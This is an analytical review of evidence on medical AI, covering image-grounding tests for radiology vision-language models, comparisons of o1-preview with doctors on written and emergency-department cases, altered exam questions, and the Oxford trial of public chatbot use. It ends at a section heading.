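*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) compares four models on Italian medical questions whose images the researchers had replaced with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25%, and the other models' by less than 10%. GPT-4o may rely more on images, or it may just decline to answer more often when it has none, so removing images is an imprecise test of how much a model relies on them.

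*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding is present, the researchers kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the right answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The researchers counted how many originally correct answers changed.

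| System | What it receives | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | image and question | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image and question | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | image and question | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | image and question | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
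| Mistral-Small-4-119B | image and question | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | image only | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. In 452 of the questions the finding is always present, so always answering yes earns a perfect score on them. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on these questions without receiving any image. Mistral changed its answers about equally often after either image swap, so it was reacting to the new image but not to the disease.

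Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the models that do use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray showed the opposite. The classifier in the last row, which receives only the image, kept about 40%, so a good part of the failure to switch must come from misreading the image rather than ignoring it. The differences between findings are more useful to a doctor. The systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of those about atelectasis.

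When given a photograph of a cat instead of the X-ray, Gemma usually replied that it could not answer because there was no chest, which made the failure easy to recognize. Qwen and the small MedGemma answered no to every question about a finding in the cat photograph, which looks like a normal X-ray result.

### Radiologists and models on hard cases

Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists answer a balanced set of 200 of these questions. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. None of the systems was a leading commercial model, and the questions were fairly simple.

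*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tests the commercial models on 50 CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. Researchers at the CRASH Lab of Ashoka University in India chose difficult cases of the kind that separate experts from beginners. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface, with scores of 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50.

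One of the 50 cases showed an inflamed appendix. GPT-5 did not locate the appendix, wavered between two forms of intussusception (one piece of bowel sliding into another), considered Crohn's disease and settled on the wrong answer. Datta and colleagues regard this as typical of the errors in their first test: poor localisation, jumping to a diagnosis too early, and failing to commit to a specific one. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, with signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat, and excluded several conditions that look similar. One good example does not show how often Gemini works this way, and Asadi and colleagues found that models write equally fluent descriptions of images they never received.

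The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models. A correct answer gains more points the more confident it is, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one would gain at the same confidence, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would have to be right 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match Fable 5.

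On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first and nearly matched the radiologists. Models fell further behind on the test's score because many gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and several would have scored higher by declining more often. Open models and models trained specially for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. A hospital that uses a model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a radiologist needs high confidence to indicate a correct diagnosis, and on this test it often didn't.

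Language models are also weak at reading images outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam in a picture. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but were consistently right across related versions of a task only 85.8% of the time. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Similarly, most systems in LiveCraft did better with a text description than with screenshots.

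### Reports that mark where each finding is

A report is easier to check if each sentence points to a place in the image. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) describes RadGrounder, a model trained to write the four coordinates of a box as ordinary tokens in its text. Alternatively, one model can write the report and a second program can find the place each sentence describes. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) describes a program that does this, MedGrounder, which can be added to an existing report-writing model. A box added afterwards shows the doctor where to look, but it doesn't show that the first model based its sentence on that spot.

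The usual score for a box that a model draws around a finding is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box and the radiologist's box share, divided by the total area that the two cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. *RadSight* (2026) includes an example in which a radiologist's box marks a pneumothorax. From the box coordinates, the RadSight model's IoU is 0.83. An earlier model, Hulu-Med, drew a box that contains the right spot but covers about a third of the image, so its IoU is only 0.06. In a second example, of atelectasis, RadSight scores 0.70 and another model, Lingshu, scores 0.40. RadSight's developers picked both examples, so they illustrate the measure but are weak evidence of typical performance.

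RadFact scores both the sentences in a generated report and the boxes that mark their locations on the image, because a correct box is of little use beside a false sentence. A language model first checks whether the radiologist's report supports each sentence, and the supported sentences are then checked for the right location. The result depends heavily on how strict the location check is. *EviGround-CT* (2026), which links report sentences to regions of a chest CT, accepts a location if the predicted and reference regions have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.10 or if their centres lie within 30 millimetres of each other. Under that rule, a mark near a one-centimetre nodule can be accepted even if it doesn't touch the nodule.

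A model can also place a box in roughly the right spot without reading the image, because an enlarged heart is always in about the same part of the chest. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) accounts for this by comparing models with a baseline that, for each type of finding, predicts the average of the radiologists' boxes from other patients. A model's boxes are evidence that it reads the image only to the extent that they beat this baseline.

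To test whether answers depend on the relevant part of the image, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked. In the three multimodal models that use the image, this changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers, while blacking out a region of the same size in a corner changed between 3% and 10%. The marked region therefore matters, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was covered. Some of those answers may rest on a second affected area that the researchers left uncovered, or on other visible signs, since even the image-only classifier changed only 6.3% of its answers. The models were no more confident when their answers depended on the marked region.

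### Showing that a model used the image

The best evidence that language models use medical images comes from studies that also cast doubt on it. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options in the 175 questions with irrelevant diagnoses, GPT-5 scored 90.9% with the images and 20% without them. Part of the task is easy, since an irrelevant diagnosis may not fit the body part in the picture, but the text alone did not help the model.

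In a stronger experiment, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as a sign of brittleness. But a model that ignored the images would have given the same answers both times, so after the swap it could have been right on at most the 16.7% of questions it had previously got wrong. GPT-5 must have used the images on at least 35% of the questions, apart from random variation between runs. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

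Real consultations give more mixed results. *MedRealMM* (2026) covers questions that Chinese patients sent to doctors online with photos that mattered for the reply. The few specialised medical models that accept images gained less than six points from the photos, substantially less than general models did. In *IMCBench* (2026), withholding a photo of a skin problem from a simulated consultation had only modest effects, partly because the patient could describe the problem's colour, shape and size.

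A convincing test has to pair each question with equal numbers of images that require opposite answers, so that always giving the same answer scores only 50%. It also needs a comparison with a text-only model trained on the same kind of questions, because one without that training may miss the clues that Asadi and colleagues' small model exploited. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also tests models on the answer options alone, with neither question nor image. When a model is tested without an image, the prompt should not mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most categories of question when the prompt mentioned this and asked for a guess, which makes a benchmark look harder to answer without images than it is. The scoring should give credit for declining to answer.

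The cases should be private, as RadLE's are, and should include healthy patients. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) simulates a British radiology exam in which about half the X-rays in the older format were normal, which penalises candidates who find disease everywhere. Radiologists should also read the same altered images as the models, since a swapped image or a black box can make a case harder for anyone. Lotfinia and colleagues' audit comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it covers only open models and yes-or-no questions. RadLE tests the leading commercial models on private cases, but it compares their accuracy only when the images are in place.

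## OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases and emergency records

A medical record contains the radiologist's written description of an X-ray, so a language model that works from the record does not have to read the image. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of models and doctors on this kind of material. The study tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five sets of written cases and its successor, o1, on the records of 76 emergency patients, and compared their answers with those of several hundred doctors and other clinicians.

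OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, and has since replaced both, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported superhuman performance in every experiment. The published version drops the word "superhuman" and lists tasks on which o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models. Its abstract still states that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, which is more than the results support.

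### Five sets of written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons through a difficult hospital case before learning the diagnosis. Developers of diagnostic software have tested their programs on these cases since the 1950s. For each of 143 cases, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. The list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and had it at the top in 52%.

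Two doctors graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A list scores 5 if the exact diagnosis appears anywhere on it. One patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview put anthrax first, tularemia second and the right infection third. Its list scored 5, and Brodeur and colleagues present the case as a correct diagnosis. GPT-4 never named the bacterium and scored 3. The scale suits a tool that gives doctors ideas, but it doesn't measure the alarm and extra tests that a wrong first guess can cause.

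Some of these cases could have been in the model's training data, which ended in October 2023. o1-preview's list contained the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before that date and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, only 34 cases came from after the cutoff, so the true rate on new cases could be from about 56% to 87%. The comparison therefore rules out only a large effect of memory.

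The other four sets came from earlier studies, which also supplied the scores of GPT-4 and the doctors.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the reasoning in writing (20 cases in four stages) | perfect score on 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 for senior doctors, 16 of 72 for trainees |
| Listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss (18 of the same cases) | median 92% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
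| Deciding on the next steps in care (5 cases) | median 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 to help |
| Diagnosing cases that were never made public (6 cases) | median 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 to help |
| Estimating how likely a disease is before and after a test (5 cases) | similar to GPT-4 | similar to o1-preview | much more varied |

The near-perfect score in the first row measures how completely a written note documents the reasoning, so a doctor who reasons well but writes little can score lower. On the same cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than anyone else at listing the dangerous diagnoses, which matters more to a patient.

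On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than doctors using their usual reference tools, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41 points. Six cases are too few to settle whether the model outperforms those doctors. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room for improvement. The cases are still useful evidence because their owners had kept them private to prevent memorization, and o1-preview did very well on them.

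On the probability questions, o1-preview was clearly better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians only for the case about reduced blood supply to the heart.

The graders marked o1-preview's answers on these sets separately from the doctors' answers, which other researchers had collected earlier, so more generous marking could explain part of any difference. It could matter for the narrower gaps but is unlikely to explain a 48-point lead on the next steps in care.

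### 76 patients in a Boston emergency department

The emergency test compared o1 with doctors more fairly. Brodeur and colleagues randomly picked patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who had been admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or an intensive care unit. o1, GPT-4o and two senior specialists in internal medicine each read the notes as they stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses for each point. The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

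| Point of care | What the notes now included | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | nurse's note, main complaint, age, sex, vital signs, urgency rating | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | medical history, physical exam, lab results, reports on scans, the doctor's reasoning | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | the admitting doctors' history, exam, assessment and plan | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

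At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two doctors for 42 and 38. At admission, o1 led the better of the two doctors by only two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at triage and after the emergency doctor's assessment, but not at admission. They write that o1's lead was widest at triage, where there is the least information. Its lead over the first doctor was widest there by only one patient, and its lead over the second doctor was wider after the emergency doctor's assessment.

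Two other senior doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A program had first reduced each answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations, so that writing style would not reveal the author. This worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" about the author for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled their disagreements by discussion. This disagreement makes the percentages less exact, but it should not favor the model because the authors were hidden.

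One case shows how such a second opinion could help. According to M3 Global Research, a physician survey company, a recent transplant patient taking drugs that suppress the immune system came in with breathing problems. The cause turned out to include a fast-spreading soft tissue infection that needed surgery, and the model suspected it considerably earlier than the treating doctor. But Brodeur and colleagues chose this example, and the Bond scale does not count how often a list included an equally serious diagnosis that proved wrong.

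The Science Media Centre collected outside experts' views in *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, who works on AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", because nobody in the study made a decision about a patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study doesn't analyze which patients the model fails on. o1 missed 25 of the 76 diagnoses at triage, and those misses might be concentrated among older patients or people who don't speak English.

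The sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the test does not show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease for the many people an emergency department examines and sends home. The doctors in the comparison were internal medicine specialists reading about patients they had never met, whereas an emergency doctor can go back and ask the patient another question.

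### What the notes had already settled

Diagnosing from a record is easier than diagnosing a patient in person because someone has already decided what to ask and what to write down. For example, a man might tell a nurse that he feels odd and would rather go home. The nurse asks about pain, learns that he has had pressure in his chest since breakfast, takes his blood pressure and writes a short note. The note includes the chest pressure and leaves out his irrelevant remarks, so a model that reads it doesn't have to discover the symptom itself.

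In the Boston test, even the triage notes contained a presumptive diagnosis, the nurse's first guess at the problem. Later notes added the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment, so part of the rise in o1's score from 67% to 82% must come from reading other doctors' conclusions. The two comparison doctors had the same notes, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the 82% is the score of a model working from a hospital team's notes.

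Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They tested only text, while a doctor can also see and hear how distressed a patient is. They warn that carefully edited cases may overstate how well models cope with messy data. The objection applies more to the five sets of written cases than to the emergency test, which used clinicians' unedited notes. It applies most to people who type their own symptoms into a chatbot, as volunteers did in an Oxford trial, because they have no nurse to choose the questions.

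### A stricter test of the differential diagnosis

Two weeks before the *Science* paper, *JAMA Network Open* published a study with a much less favorable headline. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 practice cases from the professional edition of the Merck Manual. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, among other things. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reported that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. But the models' failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

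Very different scoring rules help explain why these two findings seem to contradict Brodeur and colleagues' results. The Merck questions require selecting every option that applies, and a response failed unless it included all the right conditions and none of the wrong ones. The list with anthrax at the top, which earned full marks on the Bond scale, is the kind of response that would fail under this rule unless every condition on it, including anthrax, was also in the answer key.

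Suppose a question offers ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10), so under this rule it would fail about 80% of such questions despite judging most conditions correctly. The rule lowers scores for final diagnoses much less, because a final diagnosis usually needs only one right choice.

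Rao and colleagues also report a more lenient accuracy measure, on which the models averaged between 81% and 90% across all questions. This measure must give partial credit, because averages that high would otherwise be inconsistent with the failure rates. On it, the differential diagnosis scored about 21 points below the final diagnosis, whereas the gap in failure rates was more than 70 points. The strict rule therefore produced most of the larger gap, but not all of it, since the differential diagnosis was the weakest step on both measures.

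It is hard to tell whether the remaining weakness is specific to models. The question about the differential diagnosis comes early in a case, when less information is available, and the doctors in the Boston test also did worst at the earliest point. Rao and colleagues had no doctors answer the Merck questions, and write that their study was not designed for that comparison. They conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but lists with too many conditions fail under their rule as well as lists with too few, so the failure rate alone does not support this. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back some of the newer models. Each response was marked by one medical student.

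To sum up each model in one number, Rao and colleagues plotted its accuracy on the five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, and divided the area by that of a perfect pentagon. If the five accuracies in order around the pentagon are a₁ to a₅, the score is

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Grok 4, from xAI, had the highest score at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, scored 0.64. The area is meant to reward balance but does so only weakly. A model with 88% on every type of question scores 0.77, while one with 100% on four types and 40% on the differential diagnosis has the same average and scores 0.76. A balanced model's score is the square of its accuracy, which spreads the models further apart but adds little information beyond the average. The area and the average ranked the 21 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The accuracies for the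 separate steps are more useful to a hospital than either summary.

### Exam questions with the answers changed

Multiple-choice exams are the usual evidence of a model's medical knowledge. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested that evidence by taking questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replacing the right option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while one that looks for a familiar match may choose a wrong one. The study used 68 of an initial 100 questions, after a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct for each.

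| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's text assigns three of these drops to the wrong models, but the counts in its table add up.)

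The two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. This suggests that the problem shrinks as models reason more, though six models from early 2025 are a small sample.

Bedi and colleagues go too far in taking any drop as a sign of pattern matching on the grounds that the clinical reasoning stays the same. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, which a reader can find by comparing the options. To choose "None of the other answers", the reader has to decide that each remaining option is wrong outright, and a second-best treatment may not be plainly wrong. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests how often that happens. Doctors would probably lose some points too, but none took the altered test, so we can't know how much of the drop is specific to models.

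*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a harsher change in September 2026, removing the answer options altogether. It gave 12 models 2,576 questions from three collections of exam questions, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. The table shows five of the models. Its figures without options are calculated from the costs per correct answer listed in the paper.

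| Model | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 90% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 60% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86% | 49% |
| MedGemma 4B | 79% | 39% |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the 31-point drop. If a model knew some answers and picked at random among four options for the rest, a score of 82.3% would mean that it knew about 76%, so guessing would add six points. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it, for people as well as models. Some of the drop must also come from questions that hardly make sense without the options, such as those that ask which of the following is true. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in the three collections, so the drop overstates how much medical knowledge the models lack. It is still a reason not to read the 90% as the share of questions a model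 could answer for a doctor who doesn't already have four candidates in mind.

The MedGemma models lost the most. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that, and on one of the three collections the smaller MedGemma lost no more than the average model.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested memory by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The best models reproduced about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reproduced 9%. The models may have inferred some of these from distinctive options. With the options provided, the models scored only 7.4 points lower on the questions they could not reproduce, so memory probably does not account for most of their exam scores. The test may miss some remembered questions, though, because recognizing a question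 is easier than writing it out from its answer options.

A right choice can also rest on bad reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports a test of four smaller open models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist training, in which each model had to give a reason for rejecting every wrong option. Qwen3-8B rejected at least one wrong option for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers. The share was lower for Gemma-3-27B (13%), MedGemma-27B (15%) and Qwen3-14B (19%). The models were no less confident in those answers than in the soundly reasoned ones. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge could misread the reason for rejecting a negatively worded option.

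### Choosing a treatment

A treatment decision often has several reasonable answers, and the best one depends on the patient, whereas a diagnosis usually has one right answer that later tests can confirm. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* (2026), Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how doctors make these decisions, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, or have regular checks and be treated only if the cancer grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men, fewer than three in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years with either approach, though it spread about twice as often with monitoring. One man is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat, and has seen radiation leave a friend much weaker,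 so his doctor recommends monitoring.

Parsons argues that doctors keep their advantage in this kind of judgment, but the example supports a narrower point. The doctor recommends well because she has treated the second man for years and knows about his heart and his friend. A model given the same facts might recommend the same thing, though Parsons reports no test of that. Without those facts, a model could only describe the two options.

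The best evidence that models can weigh treatments comes from the five cases on next steps in care, where o1-preview scored 89%. Brodeur and colleagues took the cases from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 practicing doctors answered open questions about what to do next, half of them with help from GPT-4. A panel of 25 experts had agreed in advance which answers would earn points. Length is unlikely to explain o1-preview's lead. Longer answers may earn more points because they can mention more of the right steps, but GPT-4 also writes at length and scored only 42%.

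Five cases cover very little of medicine. They also stated the relevant facts and had an agreed answer, so they could not test the choice between Parsons's two patients, where the right answer depends on what each man can accept. Rao and colleagues' cases have the same limit. On their lenient measure, models scored about 13 points higher on treatment questions than on the differential diagnosis, and about eight points lower on treatment questions than on the final diagnosis.

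Roesch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Authors’ Response to Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, note that highly curated patient data was used in the studies where models chose treatments about as well as medical experts. The Boston records were much closer to ordinary hospital notes, but Brodeur and colleagues used them only to test diagnosis, and they concede that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with who needs care first, where each patient should go next and what to do immediately. They call for trials that follow patients from the time their doctors receive a model's advice, to find out whether it improves those decisions.

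## The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

People who ask a chatbot about a pain at home don't have notes like those o1 read in Boston. They have to work out which symptoms matter, describe them, judge the reply and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 1,298 adults in Britain. When the researchers gave three chatbots the full written cases, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots on the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time.

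### Ten cases and two questions

The Oxford team registered the design and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. They recruited participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid study volunteers, and randomly assigned them to four groups that each resembled the national adult population. Three groups had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Cohere's Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before it answers. The control group (301) could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

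Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until all three agreed on the right disposition, meaning the care the patient should seek next. The choices were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Each case described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to decide which details were relevant. Four other doctors then read the cases without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that could explain them.

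Each participant worked through up to two cases. For each case, they said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Their choice of service was right only if it matched the three doctors' choice. Their answer about conditions was right if at least one of the conditions was on the other four doctors' combined list. Each group gave 600 answers.

### The models alone and with users

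Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, 60 times per model, and asked the same two questions. They added this test after registering the trial. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
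| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the chatbot users did, but was clearly better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate above 40%. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users only as no better than the control group on either question.

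On conditions, the models did about 60 percentage points better than their users, though the scoring exaggerates this somewhat. One match counted as a correct answer, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. On disposition, the models themselves were wrong nearly half the time, so participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have improved only from about 43% to about 56% correct. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, suggests in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get much less practice with open-ended decisions.

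Participants had little way of noticing that the chatbot wasn't helping. Those who used GPT-4o were about as confident in their own answers as the control group, and more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

Out of 100 conversations, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 if they had received the whole case, but they named one in only about 69. Participants gave a relevant condition in fewer than 35 of their final answers, so in at least 34 conversations they left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had named. This drop was at least as large as the drop from 95 to 69. The estimate is rough, because GPT-4o picked the conditions out of the transcripts and may have counted some that the chatbot mentioned only in passing.

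Participants also had to pick out the right conditions from the chatbots' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were right only 34.0% of the time. Of the conditions participants went on to list, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and case, to see how the first loss happened. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones case told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

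The models also misinterpreted participants' messages. In two conversations, a model focused on a single incidental term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones when the participant provided more details. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in Britain.

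Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as whether stress could be the cause. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a participant with the kidney stone case corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion. Another held back a detail and used it to check the chatbot's suggestions.

### Two descriptions of one headache

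In one case, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. His neck is stiff and light hurts his eyes. The cause is a subarachnoid hemorrhage, potentially fatal bleeding into the space around the brain. The doctors' list of relevant conditions also included meningitis and cluster headache.

Two participants described this case to GPT-4o. One wrote of a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room, drinking fluids, taking ordinary painkillers and seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted. The other participant also mentioned the stiff neck and pain from light, but wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised this participant to go to an emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage.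 A participant who followed the first reply would have chosen self-care, the least urgent of the five options.

Bean told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the word the first participant left out was the most important detail in the case, because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Even without it, GPT-4o had reason for concern, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, as its other reply recognized. It could also have asked how the headache began.

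These two conversations don't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because each message got only one reply and a language model can answer the same message differently at different times.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether the usual tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores for identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and case, and higher than their users' scores for disposition in 26 of them. In several combinations, the model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while its users scored below 20%.

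Exam questions state the relevant findings in medical language and list the possible answers, so they don't test the steps where participants lost information, which were choosing what to mention and choosing among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues also report that exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated. That finding is less secure because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid hemorrhage, and scores from so few questions are too imprecise to rule out a modest correlation.

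Developers can test conversation cheaply by running thousands of simulated patients. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, instructed to have no medical knowledge, use simple language and invent no symptoms. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time. The models chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time on their own, so talking to a simulated patient hardly changed that result.

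The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. When they scored ten points higher on one case than on another, real participants scored only two or three points higher, and for conditions the two groups' scores were unrelated. This is probably because telling GPT-4o to forget medicine doesn't remove what it learned in training, including which symptoms belong together. A simulated patient is therefore likely to mention that a headache came on suddenly, which a real person may leave out.

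### Newer models and people who were only acting

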